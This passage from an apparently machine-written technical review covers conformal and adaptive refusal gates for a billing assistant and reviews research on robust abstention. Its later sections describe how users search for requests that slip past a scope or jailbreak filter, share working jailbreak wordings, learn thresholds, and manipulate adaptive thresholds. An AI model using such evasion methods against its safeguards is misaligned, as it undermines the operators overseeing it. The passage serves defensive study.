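The limit also applies only to the average over the stream. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one. An assistant that answered every twentieth out-of-scope request and refused the rest, without reading any of them, would have an average leakage rate of exactly 5%.

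Gibbs and Candès tested their method on daily stock prices, predicting a range for how much each price would move. They show results for four of the 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, price movements fell outside the fixed method's ranges far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's error rate stayed near its 10% target. The true price movement is known by the next day, but a billing company learns that a request leaked only if someone reads it.

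### Kotte's tests under shift

Kotte tested adaptive thresholds on language models under three kinds of shift. The first imitated gradual change by calibrating on the earlier part of each dataset and testing on the rest. A fixed threshold missed its target for selective risk in 15 of 25 configurations (60%), and an adaptive one missed it in 1 of 25 (4%). The second made the test data harder by repeating high-risk examples up to three times. The fixed threshold's failure rate rose from 8% to 56%, while the adaptive one's stayed below 12%. Both sets of results come from the paper's original run, and they may make the fixed threshold look worse than it is, because an earlier version of Kotte's code chose thresholds without the rule that stops at the first failed test.

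The third kind of shift was much larger. Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, for example moving from names in news articles to names in social media posts. With a 10% target, the fixed threshold failed on 14 of 16 transfers, and so did the adaptive threshold at each of seven step sizes. Where a threshold met the target, it did so by refusing all or nearly all requests. The models' average loss on the new datasets was 40% to 84%, so any method would have had to refuse at least a third of the requests to meet the target, and in the worst case more than four fifths.

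Kotte is right that adaptation can't make an infeasible target feasible, but the experiment may not have tested adaptation properly. Kotte's gate answers when a reliability score reaches a threshold, and the published update rule lowers that threshold after an error, so the gate answers more often after mistakes. If the code does the same, that would explain why the adaptive gate refused so few requests. On one transfer it refused only 1%, even though the model was wrong 53% of the time. In eight of its 14 failures it refused 10% or less, when a working method should have refused far more.

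Reversing the sign wouldn't fully solve the problem either. The update counts a refusal as zero loss, so it controls errors as a share of all requests, but the target was for errors as a share of answered requests.

### Certifying a threshold by betting

If a company repeats an ordinary 5% test every day to check whether a threshold meets its target, a bad threshold will probably pass by luck sooner or later. *Anytime-valid* methods let the company check after every request, and many of them work by betting.

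Start an imaginary account with £1 and bet that the assistant's error rate among its answers is below a target $\alpha$. Each answer multiplies the account by

$$1 - \lambda\,(\text{error} - \alpha),$$

where "error" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\lambda$ is a stake chosen before the result is known. If the true error rate is at or above the target, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the account's expected value never exceeds £1. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20. A company that waits for £20 before trusting a threshold has at most a 5% chance of being fooled, no matter how often it looks.

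With a 5% target and a stake of 0.5, a right answer multiplies the account by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525. Reaching £20 takes 122 right answers in a row, or 148 right answers if there is also one wrong one. At the maximum stake, 59 right answers would be enough, but one wrong answer would empty the account. The earlier section on conformal thresholds gave the same number, 59, for a single test with no errors.

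The test works even if the requests aren't exchangeable, but passing it doesn't show that the threshold will stay safe. If the requests become harder after the account reaches £20, the £20 is evidence only about the earlier requests.

### Conformal Selective Acting

In *Conformal Selective Acting* (May 2026), Khosravi and Huo use betting to choose thresholds for specialist models in places such as hospitals and law firms. An automatic check marks each output as right or wrong, and the method runs a separate betting account for each of 15 thresholds. A threshold passes when its account reaches a required total, which is higher than it would be for a single threshold to correct for testing 15. The method uses the loosest threshold that has passed and refuses everything until one does.

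On eight sets of test questions, the method never exceeded its risk target in 480 simulated streams. With one target chosen for each set, ranging from 5% to 25%, it answered 29% to 72% of questions. The paper's main example is a hospital that limits failed outputs to 5%, but at that target the method answered questions in only one of the eight sets, school mathematics. The streams also repeat the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, so they are a fairly easy test of changing conditions.

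Khosravi and Huo tested change more directly in 16 settings, with ten streams each. In their table, the method never exceeded its target, but it answered no questions in 9 of the 16 settings. This contradicts their abstract, which claims that the method is the only one of ten to combine valid risk control with "non-refusing deployment on every cell". Conformal risk control, one of the methods they compared it with, also refused everything in 9 settings.

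According to the paper's guide to its tables, a useful method should answer something in *every* setting. The method failed that standard in nine settings, more than half of the total, and met the risk target there automatically because it refused every request. One could still defend the claim with a definition elsewhere in the paper, which requires a "non-refusing" rule to act only when a safe threshold exists. If no threshold was safe in those nine settings, refusing everything was correct under that definition.

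The paper calls these settings adversarial, but the researchers made them by reordering ordinary test questions, and nobody was trying to get past the gate. Some settings put easy questions before hard ones, for instance, and others used a random order.

The guarantee also assumes that once a threshold becomes safe, it stays safe, or nearly so, until the next scheduled restart. Yet in a run where the researchers kept retraining a mathematics model, the estimated limit of safe thresholds fell three times in eight rounds. Restarting more often helps, but each restart cancels every certificate, and regaining them takes about 100 to 400 requests by the paper's estimate.

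### What feedback on answers misses

Adaptive and betting methods both require feedback on outcomes, but a company usually gets feedback only on requests the assistant answered. Users complain about bad answers, and staff can mark good ones. The company can use this feedback to make a gate stricter after errors appear, but not to determine when it is safe to loosen the gate again.

Suppose the assistant has stopped answering requests with scores above 0.1 because too many of them were out of scope. A month later, almost all of those requests might be proper billing questions, or they might be out of scope as often as before. Feedback on the assistant's answers can't show which, because it refuses these requests either way. It can find out only by answering some of them, and if nothing has improved, it will answer too many out-of-scope requests. A gate that has to guarantee its error rate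 at every moment can't take that risk, so it keeps refusing. If it starts by refusing everything, it never gets the feedback it needs to start answering.

Kotte gives a formal proof that such guarantees are impossible with feedback on answers alone. In the proof, an adversary makes the first answer wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%. The same adversary would defeat a gate with full feedback, because the gate has to decide before it learns whether the answer is wrong. The proof therefore shows that no useful gate can keep its *observed* error rate below a target at every moment against an all-powerful adversary, but it doesn't show that the missing feedback is the cause. The example with scores above 0.1 is a better reason to want feedback on refusals.

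Kotte also built a monitor that gets full feedback, including whether each refused answer would have been right. On the 16 failed transfers, it never exceeded the target, but only because it answered almost nothing. It was more useful where the target was achievable, answering 65% of requests to fill in structured data with a 10% target and 97% of requests to extract names from news articles with a 40% target.

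Khosravi and Huo get feedback on refusals by having the model answer every request and running the automatic check on each answer, even if the user never sees it. They note that if the check runs only on released answers, the gate stays valid but gets stuck at its current threshold. A billing company could also have its model draft answers that users never see, but someone would have to decide whether each draft was right.

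### Auditing refusals

The company doesn't need the hidden answers to judge whether a request is in scope, because that depends only on the request, its conversation and the company's rules. Staff can therefore label a refused message as easily as an answered one. None of the shift experiments above tested this, but it follows from the definition of scope, and it removes the main obstacle to adjusting a scope gate in both directions.

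The company doesn't have to read everything. It can audit a random sample, with higher rates where labels are most useful, and count each audited request as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Here is a plan for the five invented groups at the original 4% share, with a gate that refuses groups 4 and 5:

| Invented group | Decision | Requests | Share audited | Labels needed | Out-of-scope requests found, on average | Each counts as |
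|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer | 9,020 | 5% | 451 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | Answer | 540 | 50% | 270 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | Answer | 140 | 100% | 140 | 60 | 1 |
| 4 | Refuse | 98 | 100% | 98 | 80 | 1 |
| 5 | Refuse | 202 | 100% | 202 | 200 | 1 |

With 1,161 labels, the company can estimate that 120 of the 400 out-of-scope requests leaked. The estimate has a standard error of about 20 leaks, mostly because group 1 has so few out-of-scope requests. Labeling every refused request takes only 300 of the labels and finds all 20 customers whom the gate wrongly refused.

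Suppose a price rise then fills group 4 with unfamiliar but proper billing questions. Feedback on answers wouldn't reveal this, because the assistant refuses all of these questions. The next audit would reveal it, and the company could raise its threshold without answering a batch of doubtful requests as an experiment. The company could also use audits for the adaptive update. The simplest way would be to take a uniform random sample of all requests and update the working cap after each out-of-scope request in the sample. The limit of 3.5 extra leaks would then apply to the sample, and the company would have to estimate the leakage rate in the full stream.

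Thin audits slow everything down. Khosravi and Huo tried running their automatic check on a random fraction of requests:

| Share checked | Requests before a threshold first passed | Share answered | Runs that exceeded the risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 93% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 86% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 71% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 47% | 6 of 20 |

The theory predicts the delay, which is roughly 1 divided by the share checked, but not the increase in violations. Twenty runs are too few to be sure that the increase is real, but a company that audits 10% of its traffic shouldn't assume it will get the same protection, only later.

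Audits also miss people who have stopped asking. If the gate refuses most questions in Polish, some Polish speakers will give up on the assistant, and the over-refusal rate may fall because their questions no longer appear in the log. The company could check for this by comparing the languages and topics in the assistant's log with those of customers' phone calls.

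## When users try to get past the gate

A hostile user deliberately looks for requests with low refusal scores, unlike a price rise, which changes the requests a billing assistant receives but isn't meant to fool the gate. A cap on the leakage rate doesn't limit how often the user can send such a request after finding one.

Suppose the invented company's gate is a fixed classifier that exactly meets a 5% cap. If requests for a poem about a bill make up 5% of ordinary out-of-scope requests, the gate could meet the cap by answering all of them and refusing every other out-of-scope request. A user who discovers this will get an answer every time, and so will anyone the user tells. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) make the same point about classifiers in general in *Beyond Perturbations*, where they note that an attacker who finds a single error can repeat it.

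Most users would first have to search for a request that gets past the gate. If each try is an independent draw from ordinary out-of-scope requests, and a share $a$ of these get past, the chance that at least one of $m$ tries does is $1-(1-a)^m$.

| Leakage rate | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

In practice, a user's attempts aren't independent. Someone who keeps rewording one request for an essay may get the same refusal every time, so they are less likely to succeed than in the table. Someone who learns from each refusal will do better than in the table. So 64% is neither an upper nor a lower limit, but it shows that a 5% cap gives little protection against a user who keeps trying.

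### Small edits

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that imperceptible changes to the inputs can make an ordinary conformal method miss its target by a wide margin. Some conformal methods keep their guarantee even if an attacker changes every input, as long as each change is small. They use a *conservative score*, which *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) defines as a bound that holds for every permitted change.

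To cap leakage, the company would find the lowest refusal score that any permitted edit could give each calibration request, then use the $k$-th lowest of these worst-case scores as its threshold, as before. If the next out-of-scope request is exchangeable with the calibration requests, its worst-case score is exchangeable with theirs, and the chance that some permitted edit of it leaks is at most $a$. This holds even if the attacker knows the gate and the threshold.

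Finding the lowest score is hard because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 475 billion ways to replace two words in a 20-word message. The published methods therefore calculate a provable bound instead of trying every edit. One approach uses networks whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses software that proves properties of neural networks. If the bound is loose, the threshold will be lower than necessary, and the assistant will refuse more customers.

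The larger problem is that small edits are a poor model of rephrasing. A user can ask for the same essay in entirely different words, while changing "my tariff" to "their tariff" alters one word and can move a question out of scope. A limit on the number of changed words therefore excludes many rephrasings and still allows edits that change the meaning. Even with images, attackers often don't use subtle edits. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study in which people got explicit pictures past a filter with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle.

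An approach that takes fewer resources is to calibrate on attacked data. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that a suitable attack on the calibration data kept a conformal method near its target over a range of attack strengths. A company could have a language model disguise its out-of-scope calibration requests, much as Lei and colleagues did for OffTopicEval, and compute the threshold from the disguised versions. The cap would then cover disguises like that model's, but not necessarily ones people invent later.

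### Arbitrary requests in a batch

Goldwasser and colleagues allow the attacker to submit anything at all. Their classifier chooses between two labels or abstains. For a scope gate, the labels would be "in scope" and "out of scope", and abstaining would mean passing the request to staff. The method takes four steps:

1. Train a classifier on labelled requests from ordinary traffic.
2. Collect a batch of new, unlabelled requests, any number of which may come from attackers.
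3. Search for a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the training requests but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
4. Pass the requests on which they disagree to staff, and repeat the search on the rest until it finds nothing.

If the first classifier is wrong about many requests in the batch, the correct rule itself meets the search criteria, so the search can't stop yet. The method also never abstains on a training request, so it will rarely abstain on new requests from the same source.

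With $n$ training requests and $n$ new ones, the share of mistakes and the share of ordinary requests passed to staff are each at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of requests that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. For $d = 10$ and 95% confidence, the limit is 17% with 10,000 requests and 6% with 100,000. A realistic text classifier probably has a much larger $d$, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general.

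The guarantee assumes that one of the available classifiers is exactly right and that the definition of scope doesn't change. It also needs the batch, since *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that unlabelled examples of the new inputs are provably necessary for this kind of guarantee. The batch helps because 500 near-copies of a strange message stand out, even though a single copy may look ordinary.

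A live assistant can't wait for a batch before it answers. The company could still run such a check on each day's log, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using their method retrospectively for offensive images. This might reveal a trick that had spread among users, but only after it had worked.

### Arbitrary requests one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a batch. In its model, requests arrive one at a time, and an attacker may insert any number of hostile requests among the ordinary ones. The learner either predicts a label for each request or abstains. It then sees the true label, but never learns whether the request was hostile. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, while abstaining counts as one only on ordinary requests.

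The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and measures how much uncertainty those rules leave about ordinary requests. For each new request, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain under either label. If both labels would leave a lot, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so every mistake removes a fixed share of the uncertainty. This limits the number of mistakes, however many requests the attacker inserts.

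The best version of this result is in Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. Over $T$ requests, their learner makes at most

$$\frac{d\,\ln(1+T)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

mistakes and abstains on at most two ordinary requests on average. For $d = 10$, that is at most 320 mistakes in 10,000 requests and 480 in a million.

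This learner has to know the distribution of ordinary requests, which is a much stronger condition than having a large log. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) assumes that the learner can get exact answers to any question about the distribution. Estimating those answers from samples in the naive way would require a number of requests that grows as a power of $T$, with an exponent proportional to $d$.

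Edelman and Goel also prove that not knowing the distribution leads to more errors. In a simplified version of their argument, 10,000 requests arrive in 100 periods of 100. One period contains ordinary traffic and an attacker has made up the other 99, but the learner can't tell which is the ordinary one. Each time it abstains, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the request was ordinary. Each period may also contain a rare exception to the usual label, so each prediction has at least about a 1 in 270 chance of being wrong. Whether it predicts or abstains, the learner should expect at least about 37 errors in total, and this minimum grows with the square root of the number of requests, $T$.

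In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first guarantee that covers every class of rules with a finite VC dimension $d$ and doesn't require knowing the distribution. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off, up to constant factors. If the learner balances the two kinds of error, each is on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$ over $T$ requests. For $d = 10$ and a million requests, that is about 3,200 before an unspecified constant, compared with 480 mistakes when the distribution is known.

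These guarantees for an unknown distribution apply to attackers who choose all their messages in advance, such as users who paste prompts from a list. Attackers who react to refusals are harder to handle. Against them, Blanchard and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers contains the fifth power of the number of inputs. A common way to represent text uses 768 numbers, and 768 to the fifth power is about 270 trillion, so the bound is useless for any realistic amount of traffic. Yu and Blanchard left open whether every class with a finite VC dimension has a useful guarantee against such attackers, and the later paper also covers only classes with extra structure.

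A billing company would also have trouble meeting the other assumptions. The theory assumes a single fixed rule for what is in scope, but employees may disagree about whether complaint letters are. It also assumes that the true label is available at least after every prediction, so someone would have to label almost every request. Finally, it assigns no penalty to abstaining on a hostile request, but if abstaining means passing the request to staff, an attacker can fill their queue.

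### Learning from hostile feedback

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, assume less about the data and allow a hostile user to choose every question after seeing all the assistant's earlier decisions. The assistant draws its threshold at random from 1,000 values and adjusts each value's probability using feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Feedback on an answer applies to every threshold at which the assistant would have answered, and when it abstains, it knows the result for every threshold at which it would also have abstained. Using this extra information makes it learn much faster.

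The target is selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, averaged over the whole stream. Lee and colleagues prove that any excess over the target shrinks as the stream gets longer, if the assistant keeps answering a reasonable share of questions. Their bound is loose for short streams. With 15,000 questions and 95% confidence, it allows an excess of about 11 percentage points if the assistant answers everything and about 20 points if it answers half.

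Error rates in the experiments were lower than the bound allows. When a language model played a hostile user who saw the assistant's past decisions and tried to cause errors, the method still kept the error rate below its 20% target. In a simulated conversation with a 10% target, the error rate was about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% without abstention.

An average error rate can hide large differences between question sets, though. With a 10% target and a mixture of two sets, the error rate was 16% to 21% on the harder set and 5% to 7% on the easier one. By convention, an assistant that refuses every question also meets the target.

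The method controls wrong answers, and applying it to scope raises two problems. First, a user who wanted a free essay and got one will probably give it a thumbs-up, so the company would need feedback from its own staff. Second, because the threshold is random, a user can resend the same words and may get a looser threshold, whereas a fixed gate would at least force the user to reword the request.

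### Conf-Guard

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) handles repeated attempts by calibrating on whole conversations. It targets jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to give a harmful answer, often over several turns. The gate scores the conversation after each turn and stops it if the score crosses a threshold.

To set the threshold, the researchers collect hostile conversations and label the turn at which the model first gives a harmful reply. The paper's scores fall as a conversation becomes more suspicious, but the method is easier to follow with refusal scores, which rise. Each hostile conversation contributes one number, its highest refusal score up to and including the harmful turn, so the counting rule for leakage works as before. The gate stops the conversation in time if that highest score reaches the threshold.

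With a 5% cap, the next hostile conversation has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, even if it contains 20 tries, as long as it is exchangeable with the old ones. The 64% from the retry calculation no longer applies to 20 tries within one conversation, but it does apply if the user can start 20 new conversations and each has an independent 5% chance of succeeding.

As with the leakage cap, a better score means fewer interruptions for harmless users. Zhang and colleagues combined an existing jailbreak classifier's probability with a measure of how unusual each turn is, based on its average distance from the five most similar turns in a set of harmless conversations.

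They tested the method on conversations in which one language model attacked another, using 13 strategies, and on attacks written by people. Some of the models under attack had their normal safety training, and others had instructions to comply. These are the results when the gate checks each reply before the user sees it, with thresholds that wrongly stop 5% of harmless conversations:

| Attacks written by | Model under attack | Hostile conversations tested | Attacks that succeeded: Conf-Guard | Attacks that succeeded: best single classifier |
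|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Compliant | 89 | 47.2% | 56.2% |
| People | Normal | 86 | 19.8% | 31.4% |
| Gemini | Compliant | 208 | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemini | Normal | 208 | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT | Compliant | 208 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| GPT | Normal | 208 | 3.8% | 5.8% |

The guarantee held in all 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, apart from dips small enough to be chance. But a gate can meet its guarantee and still stop few attacks. In the first row, the guarantee was only that the gate would stop at least 44.5% of attacks. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the gate to stop 15% of harmless conversations, 19% of these attacks still succeeded with the same classifier, and none of the other classifiers did better. Capping successful attacks at 5% would therefore have interrupted more than 15% of harmless conversations.

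The gate did worse on the human-written attacks when it had to decide before the model replied, as many scope gates do. When it stopped 5% of harmless conversations, about 60% of these attacks got past the first malicious prompt. The figures for the synthetic attacks changed by less than 2 percentage points.

The synthetic results may overstate how well the gate works because the harmless conversations were also synthetic. GPT-4.1, used as a simple safety check on replies, stopped none of the synthetic harmless conversations but about 13% of the real ones. Real users ask stranger questions than language models do when told to look for information. The results from human-written conversations are a better guide to live traffic, although the small samples make each figure uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

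Even a fairly good gate can do more harm than good if attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of the invented company's 10,000 conversations are hostile, and that its gate performs as in the first row. The gate interrupts about 500 harmless customers to stop about five attacks. At the invented cost of 4 per interrupted customer, the gate is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs at least about 400.

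Zhang and colleagues also calibrated on ten of the attack strategies and tested on the other three. The guarantee still held with most classifiers but failed with some. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the same language model carried out all the attacks. A new human strategy might differ from the ten much more than those three did.

### Attackers who learn the threshold

Zhang and colleagues argue that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than it sounds. If a company draws attackers at random from a pool, for example by hiring randomly chosen teams, their conversations with its model are exchangeable, even if each attacker changes tactics from turn to turn. This is correct as long as the next attacker comes from the same pool and works under the same conditions.

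The researchers computed thresholds from past conversations, so their data doesn't show how attackers would react to being stopped by the gate. Once the company switches the gate on, attackers can learn something about where the threshold lies from each refusal. The company could collect new attacks against the live gate and recalibrate, but the recalibrated gate would differ from the one those attackers had faced. In the worst case, each round of recalibration would make the gate stricter until it refused almost everyone.

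Real attackers also copy one another. Suppose 100 attackers try independently, five succeed, and one of them posts the wording online. If 100 more users paste it in and it works each time, 105 of the 200 attempts succeed, or about 53%. A random sample of attackers wouldn't reveal this risk, because it counts each person once, even if many others would copy that person's wording.

A company can avoid the circular calibration by choosing the threshold before testing it. It could hire new attackers and let each probe the live gate for two hours. If none of 59 randomly chosen attackers succeeds, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the pool would succeed in that time. This follows from ordinary sampling, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it. If any attackers succeed, the company has to make the gate stricter and hire a new group. The result also becomes outdated as soon as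 people outside the pool discover a better method.

### Turning the gate against customers

An attacker might instead want the assistant to refuse other customers. This is difficult with a fixed threshold, but an adaptive one creates an opportunity because one user's messages can affect whether the assistant refuses another's.

In the earlier invented example of adaptive conformal inference, each leak lowers the working cap by 0.019, and each refused out-of-scope request raises it by 0.001. Three leaks in a row take the cap from 0.05 to −0.007. The assistant then refuses everything until 12 more out-of-scope requests have arrived, turning away about 288 customers. Once it starts answering again, one more message that scores below all the calibration requests makes it refuse everything again, and this time it turns away about 456 customers.

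An attacker can also loosen the threshold by sending obviously out-of-scope messages. After the assistant refuses 100 of them, the working cap rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The attacker can then get eight leaks in a row, instead of three, before the assistant shuts. The average leakage rate stays within its limit because the 100 refused messages count towards the average.

These are calculations from the update rule, not observed attacks. The closest evidence comes from a simulation by Lee and colleagues, in which a hostile user began by asking only difficult questions, which made the assistant abstain often. However, that user wanted to cause errors rather than refusals, and there were no other users to affect. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes attacks that deliberately make a conformal method less informative, but these alter the input, and an attacker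 normally can't edit another customer's message.

Goel and colleagues' theory is more reassuring because it counts every abstention on an ordinary request, whatever the attacker inserts. When the distribution is known, Blanchard and colleagues' learner abstains on at most two ordinary requests on average, even if most of the stream is hostile. So in theory, a system can learn from hostile traffic without refusing everyone, although nobody has shown how to do this with a real chatbot.

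The company could update its threshold using only a random audit of requests, counting at most one request per account each week. An attacker would then need many accounts to move the threshold much. Staff could also review any large change before it takes effect.

### Limiting tries and damage

A rate limit reduces the number of tries. If the invented company blocks an account for the rest of the day after three refusals, a user with an independent 5% chance per try has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once that day. After 30 days and 90 tries, that chance is 99%. The limit slows a patient attacker but doesn't stop one. It works best if opening a new account is difficult, for example when users have to log in with a real broadband contract.

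Rate limits also affect honest customers. If the gate refuses 3% of in-scope requests at random, only about 1 in 37,000 customers who ask three questions will have all three refused. But if it refuses half of the questions in Polish, as in an earlier invented example, 1 in 8 Polish speakers who ask three questions will be blocked. Passing customers to staff after the second refusal would be kinder, and staff can recognise a request for an essay in seconds.

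The company could also apply a stricter threshold to accounts with recent refusals, because they probably send a higher share of out-of-scope requests. If the share were 40% instead of 4%, the threshold calculated in the previous section would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. However, in the first invented example, 43% of refusals went to customers with proper billing questions, and many of them would rephrase and face a stricter gate.

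The company could also extend the method of Zhang and colleagues from conversations to accounts by treating everything an account sends in a month as one unit. A 5% cap would then cover all of a user's attempts that month. The company would need records from at least 19 hostile accounts, and honest customers who write often would be more likely to trigger the gate by accident.

Limiting the harm an out-of-scope answer can do is more reliable, because the limits work however many times a user tries. The company should assume that a determined user will eventually get such an answer. The database rule described earlier protects other customers' records, and the company can require staff approval for refunds. If it limits replies to 150 words and each account to 30 messages a day, even a user who always succeeds gets at most 4,500 words of free writing a day.

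These limits don't prevent an embarrassing screenshot, which takes only one reply. They also don't help much with legal or medical advice, where a short answer can be harmful. The company still depends on the gate for those topics, so it makes sense to focus most of the labelling and attack testing on them.
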